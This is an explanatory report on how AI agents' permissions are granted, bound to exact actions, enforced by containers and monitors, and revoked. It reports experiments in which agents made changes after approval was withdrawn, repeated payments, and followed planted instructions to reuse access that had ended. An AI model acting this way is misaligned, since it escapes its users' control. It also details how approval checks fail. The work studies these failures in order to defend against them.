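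Users also have little control over what the reviewer considers acceptable. They can't see its approvals as they happen, and its decisions may vary. When Li and colleagues described a case in which auto mode would approve an action and ConLeash would ask the user, all 16 participants preferred ConLeash's response. Favoring caution is easy in a questionnaire, though, and most of the same people had admitted to clicking "Always allow" just to dismiss prompts.

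Users can combine these methods. In Claude Code's auto mode, deny and ask rules still apply before the reviewer checks an action. A user could deny access to a folder of tax records, require a prompt before any payment, and leave routine commands to the reviewer. They could then focus on a few important decisions. Few people are likely to set this up themselves, since Yan's participants seldom chose "never" even when it would have had no downside for them. Developers would therefore need to provide sensible default rules.

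## Enforcing a grant outside the model

A rule that requires a prompt before any payment works only if software can recognize a payment before it happens. That is fairly easy when the agent sends a typed request through a connector, but much harder when it clicks a button on the screen.

### Typed requests and clicks

A typed request such as "delete report.docx" names the operation and the file, while a click request gives only a position. The effect of a click depends on what the app is displaying when the click arrives, which may no longer match the screenshot the model used. If a new email pushes the inbox down by one row, a click meant to delete an advert deletes the message above it, and a monitor that had approved a click at that position would not detect the error.

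Claude's access tiers avoid this problem because they depend only on which app receives the input and whether it is a click or a keystroke. To allow one particular click, the monitor has to know what is under the pointer. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) says that approval for a request to a ticket-tracking service should record the ticket's number and version, the operation, and a fingerprint of the content. Approval for a browser action should record the version of the page, the identity of the page element, the operation, and the same kind of fingerprint. The service then confirms that the element is still the same one and makes the change in a single locked step, so that nothing else can change in between.

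The monitor has to get its information about the element from browser software that the agent can't alter. Even then, knowing which button the agent clicked may not be enough. A "Submit" button on an expense form sends whatever the agent typed over the previous ten steps, so the monitor also has to read the finished form. Desktop apps are probably harder to monitor. Many describe their buttons to assistive software, but a button labelled "OK" could confirm almost anything.

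### What makes an approval binding

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes a two-part test for approvals. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. It cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time, and argues that most deployed approvals fail one part of the test. If an agent asks the user to "reply yes to continue" in a chat, anyone who can write in that chat can answer. Sending the request to the user's phone fixes this, but if the agent writes the text shown there, the user approves a description that may not match the action.

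A one-action grant has to go through several steps to pass both parts, and products have got most of these steps wrong at some point. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in which an agent did something its approval didn't cover. Thirteen were for OpenClaw, two for Claude Code, and two for the code editor Cursor. The advisories show what goes wrong, but not how often.

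First, the software has to specify the exact action, including every argument. OpenClaw once saved an "Allow Always" approval without the command's arguments, so the approval also covered the same program with different arguments. The software also has to recognize when two differently written requests would do the same thing. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 648 pairs of requests to 27 high-risk tools. With rules written for each tool, only 0.9% of the equivalent requests passed as new actions, down from 13.9%, and the software never treated two requests with different effects as the same.

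Next, the user has to see that same action. Cursor's installation prompt once hid some of a command's arguments. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that generates the prompt's text from the recorded action and then signs that record, so the user and the later check both rely on the same record. Weng's 2026 work on consent integrity has a similar aim. Santos-Grueiro says it binds the approval dialog to the exact action, but does not list it as requiring that the approval still be valid when the action runs.

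An approval has to apply only to the action that was approved. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a reviewer can approve sending one message to one recipient, once. The monitor keeps lists of issued and used approvals. If the agent produces the same message again from another source, it needs a new approval. An approval also can't override other rules, such as a limit of one email per task.

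Just before an action runs, the software has to check that nothing relevant has changed since the user approved it. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions*, a user approves payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the vendor. The approval no longer authorizes the payment, even though the invoice and amount are the same. OpenClaw failed this step when it ran an approved script whose content had changed since approval.

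Finally, the software should run the action once and record what happened. Santos-Grueiro recommends recording the evidence for the approval, the decisions of the monitor and the service, and the item that changed. A user could then find out whether a person, a rule or a model had allowed an action.

In 12 of the 17 advisories, the approval was too loose from the start, and nothing changed between the approval and the action. Recording approvals more strictly would therefore have prevented more of these failures than checking just before the action.

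### When permission lapses before the action

The other five advisories involved acting on an approval after the facts behind it had changed. Suppose an agent reads that it may publish a software update and starts preparing it. The owner then withdraws the approval, but the agent publishes anyway. A check on the files would pass because the files are the same. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

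Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, where "commit" means the moment a change becomes permanent. At that moment, the service must find a justification that meets five conditions:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on are still true.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The request matches the approved action exactly.
- The agent's route to the action is still open, so nobody has cancelled that branch of the work.

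One justification has to meet all five. In logical notation, with *J* for a justification and *k* for a condition, the rule is

∃*J* ∀*k*: *J* meets *k*, and not merely ∀*k* ∃*J*: *J* meets *k*.

The weaker version, on the right, lets software combine parts of different approvals. For example, an owner gives approval 3 when a ticket is at version 7, and someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later withdraws it, but leaves approval 3 in force. A program might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current version. Approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, even though nobody currently approves a change to version 8.

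The service has to check the conditions and make the change in one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse after the check but before the change. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that a service built this way never makes a change without a complete justification. The proof assumes that the approval records are accurate, that the policy lists every fact that matters, and that no change can bypass the service.

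### What agents do when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice the change themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks on local services and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent either got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent finished the task with an unauthorized change when the service didn't check.

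| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused many of the requests as possible cyberattacks.

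The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, so they could interpret the rule correctly. But only GPT regularly used the status tool after the change, in 34 of its 36 runs, compared with 12 runs for Sonnet.

The "no signal" column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in many of these runs they had no way to discover that the approval was gone. In 14 cases they could have discovered it with their ordinary reading tools, but GPT still made an unauthorized change in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

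LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its request. If the record changes during the pause, LangChain runs the approved request without checking again. Even a perfectly reliable model couldn't prevent this, because it gets no turn to stop the request. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 28 requests ran this way without valid permission. An added check blocked all 28 in matching runs.

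A coding experiment gave similar results. Agents fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code, after the owner had withdrawn permission without telling them. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published code that passed its tests in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the permission, none of them could publish. In 11 of the 12 runs with this check, they released the code to a separate staging area instead, as they had been instructed to do if they lost approval.

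Services with the check allowed no unauthorized changes in any of these experiments, but the same rule decided what the service blocked and what counted as unauthorized, so the experiments are better evidence about agents than about the check. They also show a weakness in how researchers score agents. On three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, the official scoring gave full credit for changes made after the customer's permission had ended, because the score depends only on the final state of the database.

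The check adds less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Its main drawback is unnecessary refusals. The policy in the LangChain tests tied each approval to a ticket's version number, so an edit to a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval. When a person approved two changes to the same ticket together, the first change raised the version number and the service refused the second. An approval that named only the relevant fields would avoid some of these refusals, but someone would have to work out which fields are relevant.

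Commit-time authorization also requires the service itself to check for approval before saving a change. A company can add this check to its own ticket system, but someone whose agent works in an ordinary desktop app can't add it to the app, which saves changes without one. A monitor outside the app can at best check just before the click, which leaves a short gap before the change is saved.

### Running an approved action only once

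Suppose a user approves a $500 transfer, and the software gives the agent a single-use token for it. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent treats the transfer as failed and requests it again. If the software only records that the first token is spent, it may issue a second single-use token, and another $500 leaves the account even though the user approved only one transfer.

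Xu and colleagues found that agents often repeat requests like this. They tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, each with an unclear outcome, and agents repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation went missing, 46% after a timeout and 24% after the agent restarted or handed over the work. A bad connection can therefore cause a double payment without an attacker, though agents would repeat far fewer requests in everyday use, where fewer outcomes are unclear.

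Their system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the approved action and the user's confirmation, separate from any token. The record moves through three states:

issued → prepared → committed.

CapLease marks an action as prepared before it contacts the outside service, so two copies of an agent can't both start it. If no response arrives, CapLease tries again with the same identifying key, and the service recognizes the repeat and returns the earlier result. In tests, CapLease prevented all duplicates, but so did a plain server ledger that kept the same records, which suggests that the lasting record matters more than the token's design.

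*Agenra* handles failures more strictly. A permit is used up as soon as the action starts, even if the tool fails, so the user may have to approve the same message twice. CapLease spares the user that second prompt, but it needs a service that ignores requests with a repeated key. Without such a service, CapLease can limit how often the agent starts a payment but can't guarantee that the money moves only once. A click on a website's "Pay" button carries no such key unless the website adds one, so an agent that clicks again after the page freezes could pay twice.

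CapLease also relies on accurate tool labels to determine which actions need approval. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action. A permission monitor that relies on a connector's description of its tools would have the same problem.

An agent can still complete a task after one of its actions is blocked. In 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 when they got a refusal without a reason, 37 when the refusal included a structured reason, and 55 when the software also used the reason to guide a new plan.

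### Harm that an exact approval allows

An approval can pass all these checks and still lead to harm. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the request to send the auditor a file could match its approval exactly, even though the file held raw data.

Commands that start other programs raise a similar problem, because the software can confirm that nobody has edited a script but not that the user knew what it does. One proposal that Santos-Grueiro cites would extend the approval to everything the command sets off, but someone would first have to list those effects. The other approach is to run the script where it can't reach anything important.

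### Separate Windows accounts and containers

To keep agents from running with all their user's rights, Microsoft first previewed a feature that gives each agent its own account and desktop session. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which followed, offer several kinds of separation under one set of rules. They entered preview in June 2026 and became generally available on 7 October.

"An agent cannot be its own security authority," Microsoft writes in its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*. Its example is a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and read the live server's settings, but it shouldn't change those settings, even if that looks like the quickest way to finish. The developer lists the files and network destinations the agent may use, and the container blocks everything else, whatever the model or its code attempts. The agent can't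 add to the list because it is outside the container's reach.

A developer can choose from four types of container, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains.

| Container | What separates the agent from the rest of the computer | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Limits on the files and network connections a program can reach | Quick jobs, such as running code the model has just written |
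| Session | A separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and work in apps with windows |
| WSL | A Linux environment inside Windows | Linux programming tools |
| MicroVM (experimental) | A small virtual machine that relies on the processor's own isolation features | The riskiest work |

Process containers also run on macOS and Linux, using the sandboxes available there. They are the lightest option. MicroVMs isolate the agent more strongly but need more memory and management.

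A computer-use agent needs a session container because it works by looking at a desktop and clicking. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026), session isolation also keeps the agent away from the user's input devices. This should help with the first part of the approval test, because the agent can't press "Allow" for itself if the permission prompt appears on the user's desktop and the agent can click only on its own. OpenAI has to use a product rule to forbid Codex from doing this, whereas a separate session makes it impossible unless the isolation fails.

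Running the agent under a separate account doesn't limit what it can do in online accounts the user signs in to inside the agent's session. On Windows, the agent can still access the user's documents if the user consents to folder access.

Protection also depends on which parts of the agent run inside the container. Microsoft says developers can contain the entire agent or only parts of it, such as its plugins or the code it generates. *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. This is convenient for a programmer, but any part of the agent left outside the container still has the user's rights. A product that advertises MXC support may therefore isolate much less of the agent than a buyer would assume.

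### Enforcement, learning and permissive modes

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes that help developers adjust a container's rules when they don't know what an agent will need. Enforcement mode blocks anything the rules don't allow. Learning mode also lists the blocked attempts in a report. Permissive mode records attempts that break the rules but doesn't block them, although other Windows protections still apply.

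Learning mode is safer for working out the rules, but it may take many rounds because an agent that can't open the first file it needs may never request the second. Permissive mode can reveal everything the agent tries to do in one run, but it also lets the agent do it, so it belongs on a test machine with nothing valuable on it.

In both modes, the report lists what the agent tried to use, which may be more than it needed. Agents in Yang and colleagues' tests often chose powerful tools when weaker ones would have worked, and a developer who copied such choices into the rules would make the excess access permanent. If the agent had followed a planted instruction during the test run, the report would also include the attacker's requests. Someone has to check whether the task needed each item.

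These reports are available only for process containers on Windows, so a developer whose computer-use agent runs in a session container has to find the right permissions without them.

Codex, GitHub Copilot and Nvidia's OpenShell already support MXC, and Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that plan to. Two features for employers were still to come in October. One will let administrators set their own limits on process containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. The other will distinguish an agent's activity from the employee's. Until that feature arrives, a company may struggle to tell from its records whether the agent or the employee opened a file.

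### A payment inside a container

A container limits which files and websites an agent can reach, while an exact approval limits what it can do there. For the monthly expense claim, a container could restrict the agent to the receipts folder and the bank's website. A planted instruction then couldn't make it read the user's tax records or upload the receipts to an unknown site. But the container can't block a payment to a stranger while allowing one to the company card, because both go through the bank's website. An approval that names the payee and the amount can prevent the wrong payment, provided the bank or a connector checks it before the money moves.

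If the agent pays by clicking through the bank's website, that check is usually missing. The container allows the connection, and the monitor can detect only that the agent clicked somewhere on an approved page. For now, it is safer for the agent to fill in the payment form and for the user to read and submit it, in a session where the agent can't submit it itself.

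## Ending a grant: expiry, revocation and leftover access

Once the user has submitted the payment, the agent no longer needs the receipts folder or the bank's website, but closing the conversation may not end its access. The agent may have asked a helper agent to chase a missing receipt, scheduled a job for next week, or saved the bank balance in its notes. Revocation (taking back a grant so that nobody can use it) has to deal with all three.

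### What complete revocation requires

Five things have to happen:

- The agent can't start any new action under the grant.
- Someone decides what to do about actions already under way, such as letting them finish or blocking them.
- Helper agents lose the access they received through the grant.
- Online services stop accepting the tokens behind the grant, including any tokens that the agent obtained with them.
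- The user gets an account of the data the agent has already copied, because ending access doesn't delete the copies.

The stop keys and approval lists in today's desktop agents mostly deal with the first of these and part of the second.

### Stopping an action under way

The first time Claude uses the computer in each turn, the user gets a macOS notification that pressing Esc will stop it. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc anywhere aborts the current action immediately, and Ctrl+C in the terminal also works. Claude then restores the windows it hid and returns control to the user. Claude Code intercepts the key press so that a prompt injection can't use it to dismiss a dialog box.

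A stop key is much safer than typing "stop" into the chat, as Summer Yue did, because a typed message works only if the model reads and obeys it.

Pressing Esc doesn't revoke Claude's app approvals, which last until the session ends. So does its lock on the screen, which keeps other Claude sessions from controlling the computer. If the user presses Esc because Claude opened the wrong email and then tells it to carry on, Claude can reach everything it could before. After the session ends, computer use stays enabled for that project, and the terminal app keeps its Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions.

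An action can also take effect after the user has cancelled it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small programs without a model, so the results depended only on the toolkit. In all six, at least one kind of action still took effect after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled. An agent built with one of these toolkits could therefore send an email after telling its user that it had stopped.

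Time limits sometimes failed in the same way: the toolkit reported that time was up, but the action still finished afterward. OpenAI's toolkit avoids this in one case by not allowing a time limit on a kind of tool it can't interrupt.

These tests show that late actions are possible but don't measure how common they are. The damage is normally limited to the one action in progress. Khan also built a gate outside the toolkit that blocks any further actions from a cancelled run. It adds about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if every action has to pass through it.

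*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found documented pause or stop controls for only 20. Four agents that act on their own had no such controls documented: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which probably makes people hesitate to stop one that misbehaves.

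The law doesn't yet require much more than a stop button. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have one, or something similar. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that this suits an escalator better than an agent, because stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

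### A file that closes when the tests pass

A stop key works only if someone presses it. Access could instead end when the reason for it ends, which is the idea behind PORTICO, a permission monitor for coding agents released in June 2026. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for the access an agent keeps after the part of the task that justified it is over.

PORTICO works from a contract, a set of rules written before the task starts. The contract lists the agent's initial access, the extra access it may request, the access it can never have, and the events that end a grant.

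In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting, which limits how long a program waits for a response. The change starts in `src/api.py` and has to carry over into `src/serialization.py`.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test file and a program that runs the tests.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids them.
3. It asks for the serialization file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO grants access.
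4. The agent reads the file and edits it.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the grant.
6. The agent tries to use the serialization file again, and PORTICO refuses.

For each grant, PORTICO creates handles, such as `g0001:r1` for reading and writing the serialization file. A handle is only a reference; PORTICO keeps the record of which task, file and kind of action the handle covers, and of its epoch, which identifies one period of access. The handle appears among the agent's options at its next step, and the agent has to use it to open the file, even if it knows the file's name.

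When the grant closes, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options. If the agent tries to reuse a handle that is still in its conversation, PORTICO rejects the attempt before it has any effect, because the epoch is over. To regain access, the agent needs a new grant, which requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase of work.

In slightly simplified notation, PORTICO allows an action *α* only if

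global_ok(*α*) ∧ phase_ok(*α*) ∧ (init(*α*) ∨ live(*α*)).

The action must not break a general ban, and it must fit the current phase of the task. It must also rest either on access the agent had from the start or on a grant that is still live. If *V*ₜ is the set of actions available at step *t*, and the grant behind *α* closes at step *c*, then

∀*t* ≥ *c*: *α* ∉ *V*ₜ.

A new grant for the same file doesn't break this rule, because it comes with a new handle and so counts as a different *α*.

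A test that PORTICO launched or the software that manages the workflow can close a grant, and a user can revoke it, but the agent cannot end it. If the model writes that a subgoal is complete, PORTICO only logs the sentence. If closing a grant depended on the agent, a misled agent could keep its access by never declaring the work finished.

Programming is well suited to grants that end when the task is finished, because tests give a clear signal of completion. An expense claim might have such a signal too, when the employer's system confirms that it has received the claim. Tasks with no clear end would still need a time limit.

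### The same grants, closed or left open

To measure the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the agent the same access at the same moments but never took it back.

| Attempt to reuse access after the work was done | PORTICO | Same grants left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again, 10 runs | 10 of 10 rejected | 10 of 10 permitted |
| Forbidden writes by a script with an old handle, 6 cases | 0 of 6 went through | 6 of 6 went through |
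| Forbidden actions by a live model, 6 cases | 0 of 6 went through | 6 of 6 went through |

In the first test, both versions completed the task in all 10 runs and stayed within its scope, so nobody could have told them apart from the finished work alone. In the last test, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B used its access properly once and then received a planted instruction to use it again. Of the six cases, two involved writing files, two changing version-control data, and two connecting to dummy network addresses.

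These tests are very small and tightly controlled. The comparison version had no way to close a grant, so its results were almost certain in advance. The tests show that PORTICO's mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse leftover access. In a separate trial on 14 tasks from real Python projects, the agent did nothing forbidden under any of the six arrangements, including full access.

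It is also unclear whether hiding options from the agent adds much once the monitor blocks them. In one set of 20 runs, the monitor blocked 67 forbidden requests under PORTICO and 84 when the agent could still see a broad list of options. A smaller check found the reverse, with 48 blocked under PORTICO and 39 with the broad list. No forbidden request ran in either case.

Closing grants can keep agents from finishing their tasks. Across 42 combinations of task and model, agents finished 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. The 11 failures occurred when a grant closed too early, the contract offered no way to reopen it, or the agent didn't ask for access again. Leftover access, unlike an unfinished task, is usually invisible to the user.

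Someone also has to write each contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. The serialization file could be requested only because the contract's author had foreseen the need for it. The tests didn't cover browser tools or connectors to online services, where an action may already have been sent when the grant closes. In that case, the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect.

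### Withdrawing access from helper agents

PORTICO controls one agent through one monitor. Revocation becomes harder when the agent delegates. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a travel coordinator that passes some of its authority to two helpers, one to hold flights and one to reserve hotels. If the user withdraws the coordinator's access, both helpers should lose theirs, but they may already have work waiting in systems that the coordinator doesn't control.

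In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026), Zhu and Wang explain why the usual signs that an agent has stopped don't prove that its access has ended.

| Sign that the agent has stopped | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | Helpers or queued messages complete the work |
| The agent's process exits | Remote tasks and scheduled jobs keep running |
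| A service revokes the agent's token | Other tokens obtained with it still work, and the service completes jobs it has already accepted |
| One service has nothing outstanding | A message from another service arrives a moment later |

Suppose the user cancels a trip after the hotel agent has reserved a room and queued a message to confirm the reservation overnight. The coordinator acknowledges the cancellation, its token stops working and its process exits. The queue still delivers the message, and the hotel charges the user.

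If a colleague also relies on the hotel agent, the user can't just shut it down, because the colleague's bookings never depended on the user's permission and should continue. *VERA* (2026) aims to cut a single link between two agents without removing authority that the helper validly holds from someone else. Token revocation under OAuth or MCP isn't designed to do this.

However, if the hotel agent keeps running for the colleague, it might also complete the user's cancelled booking. Zhu and Wang therefore record whose authority each piece of work depends on. If either person, A or B, could authorize a booking alone, they write its support as {{A}, {B}}. When A withdraws, the booking can continue on B's authority, but only after a fresh check and an explicit switch to that authority. If the booking needs authorization from both, its support is {{A, B}}, and it can't continue once either withdraws.

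Their procedure has four steps:

1. A central ledger retires the grant, and from then on nobody can issue or widen access under it.
2. Each service installs a fence, a rule that refuses any later action relying on the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for whatever is left, such as tasks, tokens, timers and reservations. It closes them, moves them to someone else's independent authority, or produces a receipt showing that it accepted the action before its fence was in place.
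4. The system combines the services' reports and matches every message sent with a record of what became of it.

The receipts in the third step matter because, after the ledger retires the grant, an action can still go through at a service that doesn't have its fence yet. The matching in the last step detects a message in transit between two services when neither has anything outstanding.

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the retired grant can't cause any more protected actions. "Not quiescent" means something is still active, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. If a service never responds, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the system waits.

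Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a local system, with no real outside services. In both cases where the test only cancelled the task, a late action still went through. It also went through when the ledger retired the grant but the service had no fence. When the ledger retired the grant and the service had a fence, the service refused the late action, even after a restart. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang expected, so their software follows their design, but the tests don't show that companies could get hotels, banks and email providers to take part.

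Most services probably wouldn't do this for now. An ordinary hotel website doesn't install a fence or list its unfinished jobs for someone else's agent. If an agent booked the room by clicking through that site, the accurate verdict after a cancellation would usually be "indeterminate", and the user would have to check the booking.

### How quickly a token stops working

Even with a single service, revoking a token may not take effect at once. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes two main options. In one, the service checks that a token is still valid every time the agent uses it, which makes revocation fast but means every action has to wait for an extra network request.

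Alternatively, each token can last only about five minutes, after which the agent has to renew it, and the renewal fails if the user has revoked access. Most actions then need no extra check, but the agent may be able to keep acting for up to five minutes after the user revokes its access. That delay is reasonable for a calendar but long for a bank account. When helpers delegate to further helpers and the user can revoke access at any point in the chain, checking a token takes longer the deeper the chain goes.

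### Access that ends without a visit to settings

Codex's short-lived permission to unlock a locked Mac ends as soon as someone touches the keyboard or mouse. OpenAI built this feature, called locked use, on an Apple plug-in that takes part in unlocking the Mac, and other apps can't use it to unlock the computer.

The owner takes back the screen by using the computer, without needing to find a setting or know what Codex is doing. A stranger who touches the keyboard gets a locked screen. Codex's file edits and shell commands are governed by separate settings, though, and may not stop when the screen locks. Someone who wants everything to end should also stop the task.

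Persistent approvals take more effort to revoke. The user has to remember an "Always allow" approval in Codex and remove the app from the list in the Computer Use settings. Doing so doesn't change the Mac's own permissions, and macOS permissions granted before version 27.3 stay valid after the update.

Android 11 automatically resets an app's permissions if the user hasn't opened the app for a few months (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). The reset covers permissions that the user granted through a prompt, such as camera access, so the app has to ask again. In December 2021, Google began extending the feature to phones running Android 6 and later.

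On Android 12 and later, the system also stops an unused app from running in the background. The Android Open Source Project calls this hibernation. The user gets a notification listing the affected apps, and opening an app ends its hibernation.

The reset skips some apps that employers use to manage devices, as well as permissions fixed by company policy. An app that works mainly in the background can also ask the user to exempt it, and an agent that runs every night would have a good reason to ask.

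A similar reset for computer-use agents would need a different trigger. Android's reset depends on whether the user has opened the app, not on whether the app has used a particular permission. Under that rule, someone who talks to an agent every day would never trigger the reset, even if the agent had used the camera only once, to photograph a receipt. A better reset would track each permission separately and withdraw camera access after, say, a month without use. Photographing receipts for a monthly expense claim would then require at most one extra prompt each time.

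### What the agent has already copied

Revocation doesn't remove what the agent has read. PORTICO leaves the conversation unchanged, so a file's contents can remain there after the grant for that file closes. Zhu and Wang likewise don't claim to erase information that an agent has seen, or to undo actions that services accepted before their fences were in place.

Copies may also exist outside the conversation. OpenAI says that a user's ChatGPT data controls apply to whatever Codex processes, including screenshots, so removing an app from the approval list doesn't delete screenshots of it. An agent with long-term memory may keep a summary of a document after the user deletes the original.

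Research on agents with long-term memory has mostly dealt with saving and finding information. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, and only 72 of them address authority, meaning what allows a saved item to influence the agent's actions. That made authority the rarest of the paper's six properties. Retrieving information came up in 269 works, auditing in 88, forgetting in 66 and rolling back changes in 27. None reported how well an agent recovered after its saved information became corrupted, or what resources the recovery took.

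These counts are estimates, because the survey wasn't exhaustive and a second reader agreed with the labels only about three-quarters of the time on properties such as authority. The true imbalance may be larger, since many of the survey's searches targeted topics such as authority, deletion and rollback. But the share of works that covered forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

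If an agent read a password or token while it had permission to open a file, it may still be able to use that secret after the permission ends. The user has to change the password or cancel the token, because ending access to the file doesn't disable either one. For ordinary documents, the user needs a record of which files the agent opened and where it sent any data. A list of approvals doesn't show this, because an agent with access to a folder may have read one file in it or all of them.
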